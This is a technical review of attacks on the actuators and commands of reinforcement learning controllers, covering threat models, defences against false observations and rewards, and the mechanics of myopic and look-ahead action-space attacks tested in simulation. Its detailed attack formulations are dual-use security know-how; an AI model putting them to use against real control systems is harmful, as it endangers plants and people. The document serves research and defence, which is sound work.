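# Defending reinforcement learning controllers against actuator attacks: what exists and what is missing

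## What an actuator attack does to a learned controller

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts what it does next time. Researchers have applied the method to driverless vehicles, robot arms, power grids and air traffic management. In many of these applications the agent is a controller whose output goes to an actuator, a device such as a motor, valve or switch that turns a signal into a physical effect. In an actuator attack, someone deliberately tampers with the actuator, or the wire leading to it, to change what the machine does without touching the agent.

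*Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (Huang, Huang and Zhu, 2021), a review of learning methods for computer security, lists attacks on actuators, and defences against them, as missing from the research. This claim is hard to check because it depends largely on what counts as an attack or a defence.

### The control loop

A learned controller might run the motor of a conveyor belt, with the job of holding the belt at a steady speed. Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant. At each time step $t$ the plant is in some state $s_t$, here the belt's speed and load. Sensors turn the state into an observation $o_t$, which may be noisy or incomplete. The policy $\pi$, the rule the agent has learned, maps the observation to a command $a_t$, here the share of full power, from 0 to 1. The motor carries out the command, the belt moves to a new state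 $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives a reward $r_{t+1}$, which is high when the belt runs near the right speed.

The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our Pi Stars*, an early account of security problems in the field, write it as four items $(S, A, R, P)$: the set of states, the set of available actions (the commands), the reward for each transition, and the probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching each next state $s'$ after command $a$ in state $s$. The agent does not know $P$ at the start. It looks for a policy that maximises the expected sum of future rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

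$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expectation of this sum from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent sends command $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. (Control engineers often prefer costs to rewards, and Huang and colleagues do too, so their agent minimises where this one maximises. Nothing else changes.)

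A common algorithm, Q-learning, builds an estimate of the best achievable Q-function from experience. After every step it corrects one entry:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - Q(s_t,a_t)\,\big]$$

The first two terms in the bracket are a new estimate of the command's value, the last term is the old estimate, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the agent moves from the old estimate towards the new one. The $a_t$ in this formula is the action the agent recorded, which is ordinarily the command it sent, on the assumption that the motor carried it out.

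### Adding to a command, replacing it, blocking it

Now suppose the policy sends 0.5 and the motor applies 0.7. Write $\tilde a_t$ for the executed command, the one the motor really carries out. An attacker can make $\tilde a_t$ differ from $a_t$ in several ways:

- By adding to the command, so that $\tilde a_t = a_t + \delta_t$. With $\delta_t = 0.2$, a command of 0.5 becomes 0.7 and a command of 0.3 becomes 0.5. The policy still steers the motor, only with an error.
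- By replacing it, so that $\tilde a_t$ is whatever the attacker likes. The motor applies 0.7 whether the policy sends 0.5, 0.3 or nothing, and the policy has lost the motor.
- By blocking it, so that no command arrives. What happens next depends on the hardware: one motor drive stops, another holds the last command it received. Security engineers call this denial of service, or jamming when it happens on a radio link.

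Addition and replacement both turn 0.5 into 0.7, so it takes a second command to tell them apart. Blocking may do irreversible damage even though the attacker falsifies nothing. Huang and colleagues give the example of a continuous denial of service on the actuator controlling a chemical reaction that is unstable without feedback.

In the older terms of computer security, adding and replacing violate integrity, and blocking violates availability. Behzadan and Munir apply the same terms to learned controllers, where an adversary violates integrity by forcing actions other than those the policy prescribes, and violates availability by preventing the agent from acting.

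To the agent, an altered command looks like a different plant. If the attacker always adds $\delta$, the agent faces transition probabilities $\tilde P(s' \mid s, a) = P(s' \mid s, a + \delta)$ in place of the true ones. This makes actuator attacks similar to environment poisoning, in which the attacker alters $P$ itself. The actuator attacker has less freedom, however, because they can only bring about next states that some executed command could have produced. They cannot push a motor past full power, for example. The effects still accumulate, because a belt that runs too fast at one step changes the next observation and therefore the next command. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this compounding along a trajectory as what distinguishes attacks on reinforcement learning from attacks on ordinary classifiers, which process each input separately.

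### Why the time of the attack matters

A learned controller is trained, tested and then operated, and Huang and colleagues observe that an attack serves a different purpose at each stage. In the simplest case, the policy no longer changes during operation. An attack that makes the motor apply 0.7 runs the belt too fast and may damage it, but leaves the policy unchanged. This case most resembles attacks on conventional control systems.

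An actuator attack during testing makes the evaluation unreliable. A sound policy may fail because the motor did not do what the policy commanded. Worse, an attacker could in principle get a bad policy approved for use by quietly correcting its commands during the tests.

During training, a learned controller has a weakness that a conventionally designed one lacks. After each step, the agent stores a record of what happened, $(s_t, a_t, r_{t+1}, s_{t+1})$. If the agent sends 0.5 and an attack changes it to 0.7, the agent records 0.5 as the action, but the reward and next state in that record result from 0.7.

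An actuator attack can make the agent prefer a worse command, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agent chooses among commands in increments of 0.1, with discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$ and learning rate $\alpha = 0.1$. In the present state, it values the command 0.5 at 10 and the command 0.4 at 9.8, and 0.5 is in fact better. Without an attack, 0.5 earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 10, so the new estimate is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$ and the stored value does not change. With the attack, the belt overshoots, the reward is 0, and the next state is worth only 8. The new estimate is $0 + 0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$, which lowers the stored value for 0.5 to $10 + 0.1 \times (7.2 - 10) = 9.72$. The agent now prefers 0.4 after a single attacked step, even though the attacker did not tamper with the rewards, the observations or the code.

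The policy an agent learns under attack depends on which commands the attacker alters. If the attacker adds 0.2 at every step of training, the agent learns values that are correct for the motor under attack, and it learns to send 0.3 wherever 0.5 is right. The belt runs correctly until the attack stops, and then it runs slow. If the attacker alters only the command 0.5, the agent has no way to compensate. That command appears bad throughout training, so the finished policy avoids it. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same process in computer-controlled physical systems, where tampering with the controller's signals during training changes the later states and rewards, and through them the learned policy.

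The false records can also affect learning after the attack ends. Many agents keep a replay memory, a store of past steps from which they draw random batches to learn from again, and Behzadan and Munir warn that manipulating the actuator can poison it. Huang and colleagues add that the learning goes wrong if the agent uses the corrupted experience without noticing the attack. If the agent commands 0.5 but the motor applies 0.7, recording 0.7 would give an accurate record, which Q-learning can use even though the agent never chose that command. But to record 0.7, the agent needs a measurement of the motor's action from an instrument that the attacker does not control.

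### Threat models

Nobody can defend a motor against an attacker who can do anything, so a claim about an attack or a defence must specify a threat model, meaning what the attacker knows, what they can change and by how much, and what they want. Huang and colleagues describe attacks in the same terms.

Behzadan and Munir divide an attacker's knowledge into information about the agent (its parameters, learning algorithm and reward function) and information about the environment (how the plant behaves). An attack is white-box if it uses full knowledge of the agent and black-box if it does not. An attacker can have one kind of information without the other. For example, a disgruntled plant engineer may know the belt well but know nothing about the neural network.

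A budget limits what the attacker can change. Behzadan and Munir give an example with camera images, in which the attacker can alter a fixed number of pixels in a frame and only one frame in every $N$. For the motor, the equivalent would be a limit on the size of the change, $|\tilde a_t - a_t| \le 0.2$, and perhaps on its frequency, such as one step in ten. If there are several motors, the threat model must also specify which ones the attacker can reach.

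Attackers' aims vary. Some want to make the total reward as low as possible. Others want to drive the agent into undesired states, such as a jammed belt. *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (Majadas, García and Fernández, 2021) characterises actuator attacks in this second way. During training, an attacker may want the agent to adopt a policy the attacker has chosen.

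These details determine which attacks a result covers. A controller that holds the belt steady against every shift of up to 0.2 offers no assurance against blocking, because blocking a command rarely changes it by a small amount. If the policy sends 0.9 and the motor drops to 0, the difference is 0.9. Much of the disagreement about whether defences for commands exist is over attack budgets like this 0.2 limit.

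### The point of tampering

The signal travels from sensor to policy to actuator to plant, and an attacker can bypass a defence by acting downstream of it. For example, a filter that removes false observations does not stop an attack on the motor. The observation is true, so the filter correctly passes it and the policy correctly outputs 0.5, but the motor applies 0.7. Training the policy to be insensitive to small changes in its input does not help either, because the attack takes effect after the policy has sent its command.

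Huang and colleagues state two conditions for a command to take effect. It must reach the actuator on time and unaltered, and the actuator must then execute it on time and accurately. Cryptographic authentication helps with the first condition by letting the receiver verify who sent a message and that nobody changed it. But it cannot make a jammed message arrive, and it doesn't help if the attacker controls the motor drive itself.

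A designer might put a defence after the actuator, such as a meter that measures the power the motor draws and a small computer that compares it with the command. This can work if the attacker cannot reach the meter, its wire or the computer. The meter is also of little use without a trustworthy copy of the command that the agent sent. Behzadan and Munir note that many agents keep some randomness in their actions even after training, which makes it harder to tell an attack from ordinary behaviour. For example, a reading of 0.7 might mean that the agent chose to try 0.7, not that an attacker changed the command.

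Feedback gives some protection without any extra equipment. If the next observation shows that the belt is running too fast, a decent policy responds by sending a smaller command. This may be nearly enough against an attacker who adds 0.2 to the command, but it does nothing against one who replaces the command, because the correction never reaches the motor. Feedback also requires sensors that sample fast enough. *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (Tan et al., 2020) cites work in control theory on attacks that change the command faster than the sensors sample and can therefore go undetected. The same literature proposes controllers that work at several rates at once as a partial remedy.

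Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, falsified commands to centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme, changing their speeds while the operators' screens showed recordings of normal readings. Huang and colleagues mention it for how it entered the plant, on an infected USB drive. The centrifuges' controllers were conventional and used no learning.

### What the 2021 review claimed

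Huang and colleagues describe the shortage of research on actuator attacks slightly differently across their review. In the introduction, they list "the study of attacks on actuators and the defensive mechanisms against these attacks" as a missing component. In the section on actuators, they find "very few studies" of attacks on the actuators of a learning agent, but many of such attacks on conventional control systems, of which they cite six. In the conclusion, they find "almost no works" on attacks against either sensing or actuating. They say most of the research deals with falsified rewards, and a few papers deal with altered transition probabilities. They also know of very few papers on denial of service against any of the signals, which they find odd because it is the most common attack on networked systems.

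The part about sensing is hard to reconcile with other surveys. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) both report that most known attacks target states and observations, and only a small share target rewards and actions combined.

The surveys agree that there is little work on actuators, but some does exist. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto and colleagues, 2017) trains an agent against an opponent that pushes on the plant. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) covers policies designed for interference with their commands. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) develops attacks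 on the command stream, and Tan and colleagues trained agents to withstand such attacks a year later. None of these four papers is among the review's 162 references.

The paper by Majadas, García and Fernández does appear there, and it lists actuator attacks as an existing kind and cites an example. Huang and Zhu, who co-wrote the review, had also described the problem earlier. Their *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the case of a drone with a learned controller whose servos malfunction because they receive corrupted control signals.

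The review may have missed these four papers partly because of their vocabulary. They refer to "action" robustness, "action space" or an adversary, so a search for attacks on actuators could easily miss them. The review also acknowledges that a few papers address missing or noisy actuating signals to improve robustness, without considering an attacker. A strict reader might put Pinto and Tessler in that group, but Lee and Tan don't belong there because both consider an attacker.

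Researchers working on the problem also thought it had received little attention. Lee and colleagues wrote that research on deep reinforcement learning had relatively ignored attacks on an agent's actions. Tan and colleagues found that actuator attacks were well studied for conventional controllers, but that the hardening of learned controllers was "relatively less studied". In 2018, Behzadan and Munir listed the actuator as a possible target, but their table of known attacks has columns only for observations, states and rewards.

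The review's claim was too strong about attacks by the time it appeared, but it is more accurate about defences. Pinto, Tessler and Tan all propose versions of the same defence, which is to train the policy under interference so that it learns to cope. This suits an attacker who changes a command from 0.5 to 0.7, but it is much less clear how it helps when the attacker replaces the command altogether.

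## How rewards and observations are defended

Most defences for learned controllers began as defences for classifiers, programs that sort things such as images or emails into categories. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) traces every defence it reviews to classifiers. An attacker can alter a classifier's input or poison its training data, so researchers already had methods to adapt when they turned to false observations and false rewards. They had much less to adapt for false commands, because classifiers don't control motors.

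### False observations

The standard model of a false observation comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They add an attacker to the Markov decision process and call the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. In state $s$, the attacker shows the agent another state $\nu(s)$ from a permitted set $B(s)$, such as every belt speed within 0.1 of the true one. The agent chooses its command from what it sees, but the plant responds from its true state. The value of policy $\pi$ against attacker $\nu$ is therefore

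$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \nu(s)) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

The attacker's $\nu$ appears only inside the policy $\pi$, which the designer chooses. A policy that sends the same command for every observation in $B(s)$ is immune to the attack in that state. An attacker who adds to the command instead in effect changes the transition function $P$, which the designer can't control.

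*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) divides the field into attacks that alter observations and attacks that alter how the plant responds, and puts attacks on commands in the second group. A false observation affects the future only if it changes the policy's decision, whereas a change in how the plant responds alters the next state directly.

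Even false observations are hard to defend against perfectly. According to Wu and colleagues, Zhang's group found that policies without randomness may fail in this model, and that a policy that is best from every state may not exist. To see why, suppose a light load needs the command 0.3, a heavy load needs 0.7, the load never changes, and the attacker can make either load look like the other. A policy that relies on the reading sends the wrong command whenever the attacker swaps it. Choosing between the two commands at random is right half the time. No single policy is best for both loads, because always sending 0.3 is best for the light load and always sending 0.7 is best for the heavy one.

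Zhang and colleagues settle for a policy whose commands change little when the observation changes slightly. During training they penalise the policy for sensitivity. For a policy that outputs one number, the penalty has the form

$$\kappa \max_{\hat o \in B(o)} \big(\pi(o) - \pi(\hat o)\big)^2$$

averaged over the observations that the agent meets, where $\kappa$ sets how much steadiness matters relative to reward. Finding the worst $\hat o$ exactly takes too long for a large network. A designer can search for it step by step, which may miss the worst case, or compute an upper limit on how far the output can move, which cannot miss it but usually overstates it. RADIAL-RL, a later method that Wu and colleagues describe, draws on techniques for verifying neural networks. Another method in their survey penalises the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input, so it never has to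 generate an attack.

The penalty has a theorem behind it. Let $d$ be the largest total variation distance between the policy's command probabilities at a true state and at any permitted false one. (This distance is the biggest disagreement between two distributions about the probability of any set of commands.) Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst attacker can lower the policy's value by at most

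$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, d$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest size a reward can have. With $\gamma = 0.9$ this comes to $182\,R_{\max}\,d$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 10, so the theorem rules nothing out unless $d$ is below about 0.055. And a policy without randomness has $d = 1$ as soon as any permitted false observation changes its command at all, even from 0.50 to 0.51. The theorem justifies the penalty's direction more than it certifies any particular controller. Training with the penalty also doesn't establish $d$ for states that the agent has never visited.

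Certified smoothing gives a more usable number. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each observation before the policy receives it. Suppose the noisy agent reaches some target for total reward with probability $p$ when nobody attacks. If the attacker's changes over the whole episode have a combined size of at most $B$ (the square root of the sum of their squares), the agent still reaches the target with probability at least

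$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $p = 0.95$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, the guaranteed probability is 0.87 for $B = 0.1$ and 0.36 for $B = 0.4$. The budget has to last the episode. An attacker who shifts each of 100 observations by 0.1 uses $B = 0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$, and at that level the guarantee is close to zero.

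The same mathematics applies to adding noise to commands if the attacker adds $\delta$ without seeing the noise. But an actuator attacker works downstream of the policy and may be able to read the noisy command first, then cancel the whole command, including the noise. To prevent this, the noise would have to enter after the attacker, in a part of the motor drive that the attacker cannot reach.

Most guarantees assume that the permitted set $B(s)$ contains only false observations that are numerically close to the true one. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, to guide the false observations. A generated image can look plausible even when it differs from the true one by much more than a small change to each pixel, in which case the guarantee does not apply. Attackers may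 also need less knowledge than defenders have assumed. Wu and colleagues describe an attack that uses false observations to steer robot arms and simulated cars without access to the victim's policy.

SAFER, a method also covered in that survey, trains against false observations using only harmless recorded data, which avoids running an attacked policy on a real machine during training. Other researchers try to detect the attack. One detector, AD3, learns the usual pattern of a policy's actions and raises an alarm when the current pattern departs from it. It is less sensitive to infrequent attacks and can raise many false alarms in short tasks. Because AD3 monitors the commands that the policy sends, it cannot detect tampering at the motor until the belt's reaction changes later commands.

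### The same error before and after the policy

If a policy has Lipschitz constant $L$, its output changes at most $L$ times as much as its input. An observation error of 0.1 therefore changes the command by at most 0.2 if $L$ is 2, and by at most 0.05 if $L$ is 0.5. An attacker who adds 0.1 at the motor makes the executed command wrong by 0.1, whatever $L$ is.

One way to get a small $L$ is to compute the policy's command for many noisy copies of an observation and send the average. When commands lie between 0 and 1, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ limits $L$ to $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, which is about 2 for $\sigma = 0.2$ and about 0.5 for $\sigma = 0.8$. But noise of 0.8 may drown out most of the information in the observation. At $L = 0$, the policy ignores its observations and always sends the same command. Schott and colleagues warn that, similarly, a policy that has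 to cope with an extremely large set of disturbances ends up giving every command the same probability.

Although $L$ cannot shrink the error at the motor, the policy still affects how the belt recovers. In a simplified example, the belt starts at its target speed, and $x$ is its current speed minus the target. A command of 0.5 holds the speed steady, and each extra 0.1 of command adds 0.05 to the speed at the next step. The policy sends $0.5 - Lx$, so it slows the belt when the belt is above the target speed and speeds it up when it is below.

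| Error of 0.1 | With $L = 2$ | With $L = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| In one observation | Speed is off by 0.1, then correct one step later | Speed is off by 0.025, and the error shrinks by a quarter each step |
| In every observation | Speed settles 0.1 off target | Speed settles 0.1 off target, but takes longer to get there |
| In one executed command | Speed is off by 0.05, then correct one step later | Speed is off by 0.05, and the error shrinks by a quarter each step |
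| In every executed command | Speed settles 0.05 off target | Speed settles 0.2 off target |

The less sensitive policy does four times better against a single false observation but four times worse against a lasting actuator attack. So on this belt, a defence for observations makes the controller more vulnerable to attacks on the motor. Raising $L$ without limit doesn't solve the problem either, because above $L = 4$ each correction overshoots by more than the last.

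### False rewards

An agent uses rewards only while it is learning, so Schott and colleagues leave reward attacks out of their survey. Reward defences are meant to help the agent learn a good policy even when the rewards may be false.

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) assumes an attacker who wants the agent to adopt a target policy and makes the smallest changes to the rewards that put this policy ahead of every alternative by a chosen margin. The defender sees only the altered rewards but knows that the attacker works this way. It therefore considers every set of true rewards that could have led to the altered ones and picks the policy whose worst return across all of them is highest.

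A choice between two commands illustrates the method. Suppose command 0.5 truly earns 1.0 and command 0.4 truly earns 0.8, and the attacker wants 0.4 to appear better by 0.1. The smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, raises the reward for 0.4 to 0.95 and lowers the reward for 0.5 to 0.85. An agent trained on these rewards always sends 0.4 and really earns 0.8. The defender notices that the lead is exactly 0.1, as an attack would produce. The true rewards could then be $0.95 - t$ for 0.4 and $0.85 + t$ for 0.5, for any $t$ from zero upwards. If the agent favours 0.4, a large $t$ makes its true return very low. If it sends each command half the time, $t$ cancels and it earns 0.9 in every case. This is less than the 1.0 it would earn by always sending 0.5, but it is guaranteed under the true rewards, even though the agent never observes them.

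The guarantee depends heavily on the attacker changing no more than necessary. If an attacker deliberately overshoots and puts 0.4 ahead by 0.3, a defender who expects a lead of 0.1 has no reason to be suspicious. The paper also covers the case where the defender doesn't know the margin.

Some methods correct faulty rewards when the faults follow a stable pattern. In their survey, Wu and colleagues describe one that estimates how often each true reward turns into each false one, then adjusts the observed rewards so that they are correct on average. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1, and faults flip one in five at random. The agent can replace each observed 1 with 1.33 and each observed 0 with −0.33. When the true reward is 1, the average of the replacements is $0.8 \times 1.33 - 0.2 \times 0.33$, or 1 after rounding, and when the true reward is 0, the average is 0. An attacker who chooses which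 rewards to flip, or who delays them, breaks the assumption of a stable pattern. In the same survey, an attack that tampers only with the timing of rewards got agents to take the attacker's chosen action in 75% of the states it targeted.

Corruption-robust learning makes fewer assumptions about the attacker's method but more about how often they attack. *Corruption-Robust Exploration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) lets an attacker alter rewards and transition probabilities in some training episodes. It measures regret, the total reward the agent loses during learning compared with always using the best policy. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2022) later achieved regret that grows roughly as $\sqrt{T} + C$, where $T$ is the number of episodes and $C$ is the total amount of corruption.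 The agent doesn't need to know $C$ in advance. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 50 corrupted episodes in 10,000 raise regret from 100 to 150.

This is the only defence here that extends fairly naturally to commands, because altering a command changes the reward and transition that follow it. However, the result applies only to problems with a limited number of distinct states and commands. It guarantees nothing useful if the attacker interferes in every episode, since $C$ is then as large as $T$. It also covers only learning and does not protect a finished policy.

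### Counting attacks and defences

The first version of the survey by Demontis and colleagues covers more than 50 papers and lists 42 attacks in its tables. A later version covers 86 papers. In October 2025, Wu and colleagues tabulated 24 attacks and 28 defences. The counts below group the entries by what the attacker alters. An attack can count under more than one heading, and many entries fit none of the three.

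| | Observations or states | Rewards | Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 attacks in Demontis and colleagues | 18 | 9 | 7 |
| 24 attacks in Wu and colleagues | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| 28 defences in Wu and colleagues | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Attacks on commands make up a sixth of the attacks in one survey and a quarter in the other, but only one of 28 defences protects commands, the action-robust training of Tessler, Efroni and Mannor. Rewards are hardly better defended, and Huang and colleagues also found defences for them scarce in 2021. On these figures, observations are unusually well defended, while commands and rewards are neglected.

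The counts in Wu and colleagues' survey are less reliable than they appear. Of the six attacks they mark as targeting actions, two copy a policy by observing its behaviour and alter no commands, and a third disrupts a team of agents through false observations, so only three remain that target actions. They describe one of their eight reward attacks as a method for helping agents learn faster. One of the 28 defences was tested on image classification, not on a controller. The survey's stated range is 2021 to 2025, though it includes many older papers. Its tables are also selective, and the list of defences omits the training method that Tan and colleagues designed specifically for attacks on commands.

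The count also depends on how a survey classifies robust training. Demontis and colleagues treat adversarial and game-theoretic training as defences, so the methods of Pinto, Tessler and Tan would all qualify. Wu and colleagues also count such methods as defences, but they put Pinto's under "competitive training" and list it as effective against disturbances in the environment. Schott and colleagues put Pinto's and Tessler's methods in their chart of attacks, because each includes an adversary that generates disturbances, so a reader would find no command defences in that chart. However, Schott's survey also treats an altered command as one kind of change in the plant's dynamics. By that broader standard, Wu's table contains at least five relevant defences, since four more deal with disturbances to the plant, the grid or the model of it. The same standard raises the count for observations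 from seven to ten, because it adds three defences against altered inputs that do not mention observations by name.

The surveys support a count of zero, one or five defences for commands, depending on the definition. One is the fairest reading of Wu's table if we count only defences explicitly aimed at altered commands, and Tan's paper adds a second. Five is too high for actuator attacks, because a policy that withstands a push on the belt may not withstand the loss of its motor.

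Habit may explain the shortage better than convenience does. Schott and colleagues point out that in a simulator, actions are as easy to alter as observations, since both are lists of numbers, while altering the plant takes more work. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* discusses attacks beyond observations, but on commands it cites only Lee and colleagues, whose paper appeared six years earlier. An action in a simulator also differs from a real actuator. Demontis and colleagues divide a self-driving car into perception, planning and control, where control includes communication with the actuators. Their tables list seven attacks on actions, but they know of no work on the security of reinforcement learning in the control stage.

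## Attacks on the commands of a trained agent

In 2019 and 2020, a group at Iowa State University published two white-box attacks and a black-box attack on the commands of deep reinforcement learning agents, whose policy or Q-function is a neural network. The attacks target agents that have finished learning, but the group also used them during training as a defence, to teach agents to cope. Every experiment took place in a simulator.

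The group's first paper, *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ends with a guess that such attacks would be hard for an agent to counter. A survey then turned this guess into a stronger claim, that nobody can defend against them. The group's later results are the best available test of that claim.

### What the attacker needs

Lee, Ghadai and colleagues give their attacker access to the command stream, the agent's training environment and the trained network. The attacker adds a change $\delta_t$ to each command, within a budget, to minimise the total reward. The agent has no active defence.

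A copy of the environment may be the hardest of the three to get. The attacker uses it to simulate what the agent will do next. In the paper's pseudocode, the copy starts from the same random seed as the original, so chance events are the same in both, but an attacker on a real conveyor belt would have to guess the next load.

### The myopic attack

The simpler attack limits each change separately. At step $t$ the attacker looks for the change that solves

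$$\min_{\|\delta_t\|_p \le b}\; \Big[ R(s_t, \tilde a_t) + \sum_{k>t} R(s_k, a_k) \Big]$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for command $a$ in state $s$, $\tilde a_t = a_t + \delta_t$ is the executed command, $b$ is the budget, and the sum covers the remaining steps of the episode. The later states depend on the altered command, but the later commands $a_k$ are the agent's own. In other words, the attacker plans each change as if it were the last one, then attacks again at the next step with a fresh budget. Any budget left over is lost.

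The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of a change to a command with several parts, such as one number for each of two engines. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes, and the $\ell_2$ norm takes the square root of the sum of their squares.

The attacker finds the change by moving the command step by step in the direction that lowers the reward fastest. If the result exceeds the budget, the attacker replaces it with the nearest change that fits, which is called projection. Suppose the attacker wants to change the commands to two engines by 0.9 and 1.2 but has a budget of 1. The $\ell_2$ projection scales both changes down proportionally, to 0.6 and 0.8. The $\ell_1$ projection subtracts the same amount from each, which leaves 0.35 and 0.65. Any change smaller than that amount becomes zero, so the $\ell_1$ projection tends to put the whole attack into one engine.

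The attacker does not know the true reward function, so it substitutes the agent's learned Q-function if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the probability that the policy assigns to each command, on the assumption that a well-trained agent rarely picks bad commands, so an improbable command is probably bad.

### The look-ahead attack

The look-ahead attack has one budget $B$ for a whole window of time, whose length $H$ the attacker chooses:

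$$\min_{\|(\delta_t,\dots,\delta_{t+H})\|_{p,q} \le B}\; \Big[ \sum_{k=t}^{t+H} R(s_k, \tilde a_k) + \sum_{k>t+H} R(s_k, a_k) \Big]$$

The norm with two subscripts measures the size of the change at each step, then combines these sizes over the window. The attacker can use $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ for either part.

The attacker simulates the copied agent and environment over the window and calculates the change the attacker would make at each simulated step if there were no limit. They project the sizes of these changes onto the budget $B$, which gives each step a share, and shrink each change to fit its share. Then they apply only the first change to the real agent, subtract its size from the budget and replan the rest of the window. Control engineers use the same replanning, called receding-horizon control, to keep a plant on course when a model's predictions become inaccurate.

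This only approximates the optimisation problem, because the attacker never compares whole sequences of changes to find the most harmful one. Instead, it gives the most budget to the steps where the unlimited change would be largest.

A simplified example shows what the attacker gains by shifting its budget between steps. In Lunar Lander, the group's main test, a simulated spacecraft has to land gently on a pad. Its main engine takes a command between −1 and 1. The engine is off at zero or below, and runs at 50% to 100% of full power above zero. Suppose an attacker can subtract a total of 1 from this command over five steps.

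| Command the agent sends | Attacker subtracts 0.2 at every step | Attacker subtracts 1 at one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full power) | Power drops to 90% for five steps | Engine off for one step |
| 0.2 (60% power) | Engine off for five steps | Engine off for one step |

The single strike is more dangerous when the lander is braking at full power just above the ground, because it removes all the thrust when there is no time left to recover. The even attack is much worse when the lander is descending gently at 60% power, because the single strike wastes 0.8 of its budget on an engine that is already off, and the agent can brake harder at the next step. A myopic attacker with $b = 0.2$ can only attack evenly, but a look-ahead attacker can do either.

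In the experiments, attacks spread over time usually did more damage than concentrated ones. With the $\ell_1$ measure over time, the look-ahead attack tended to produce a few strong peaks, and with $\ell_2$ it altered nearly every command. Lee, Ghadai and colleagues explain that the agent had time to recover between peaks: a lander that lost its main engine for a moment could often fire it again before falling too fast. Under continuous attack, it drifted further from any state it could recover from.

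### Damage in simulation

Lee, Ghadai and colleagues attacked agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly, and agents trained with a double deep Q-network (DDQN), which learns a Q-function. They ran each attack for ten episodes, with windows of 5 and 10 steps. The myopic attacker was limited to $b = B/H$ at each step, and a third attacker made random changes within the same limit.

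| Task | Agent | Budgets $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander (two engine commands) | PPO and DDQN | 3, 4, 5 |
| Bipedal Walker (four joint commands) | PPO | 7, 8, 9 |
| Bipedal Walker | DDQN | 3, 4, 5 |
| Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker (simulated walking and running robots) | PPO | 2, 3, 4 |

The paper shows the lost reward in box plots without a table of scores, so the ranking of the attacks is clearer than the exact size of their effects. Against the PPO lander with a five-step window, only the look-ahead attack reduced the reward at a budget of 3. At a budget of 5, the myopic attack reduced it slightly and the look-ahead attack reduced it severely. Spreading the same budget over ten steps generally weakened both attacks. DDQN agents lost more reward than PPO agents, perhaps because PPO agents train with some randomness in their commands and so learn to tolerate small errors. On Half-Cheetah,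 even the myopic attack reduced the reward at a budget of 2.

These attacks were large. A budget of 5 over five steps averages 1 per step, half the full range of an engine's command.

The paper attributes the look-ahead attack's advantage to its use of the agent's dynamics. That may be right, but the look-ahead attacker was also allowed larger single changes. Suppose the unlimited changes are equally large at every step, with $B = 5$ and $H = 5$. The myopic attacker uses 1 at each step. With $\ell_2$ over time, the look-ahead attacker uses $5/\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, on the first step, and replanning divides the remaining 2.76 into 1.38, 0.80, 0.41 and 0.17. Both attackers use 5 in total, but the look-ahead attacker's first change in each window is more than twice as large as any the myopic attacker can make. The random attacker had the same limit per step as the myopic one, so the experiments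 can't separate the effect of planning ahead from that of larger changes. An attacker that concentrated its budget on randomly chosen steps would have been a useful comparison.

Reward can also be a misleading measure of harm. The attack on the PPO lander kept its engines firing, so it never landed and lost reward throughout the episode. The DDQN lander crashed at once, which ended the episode before the losses could build up. By reward alone the crash can look like the milder outcome, although it would surely be worse for a real spacecraft.

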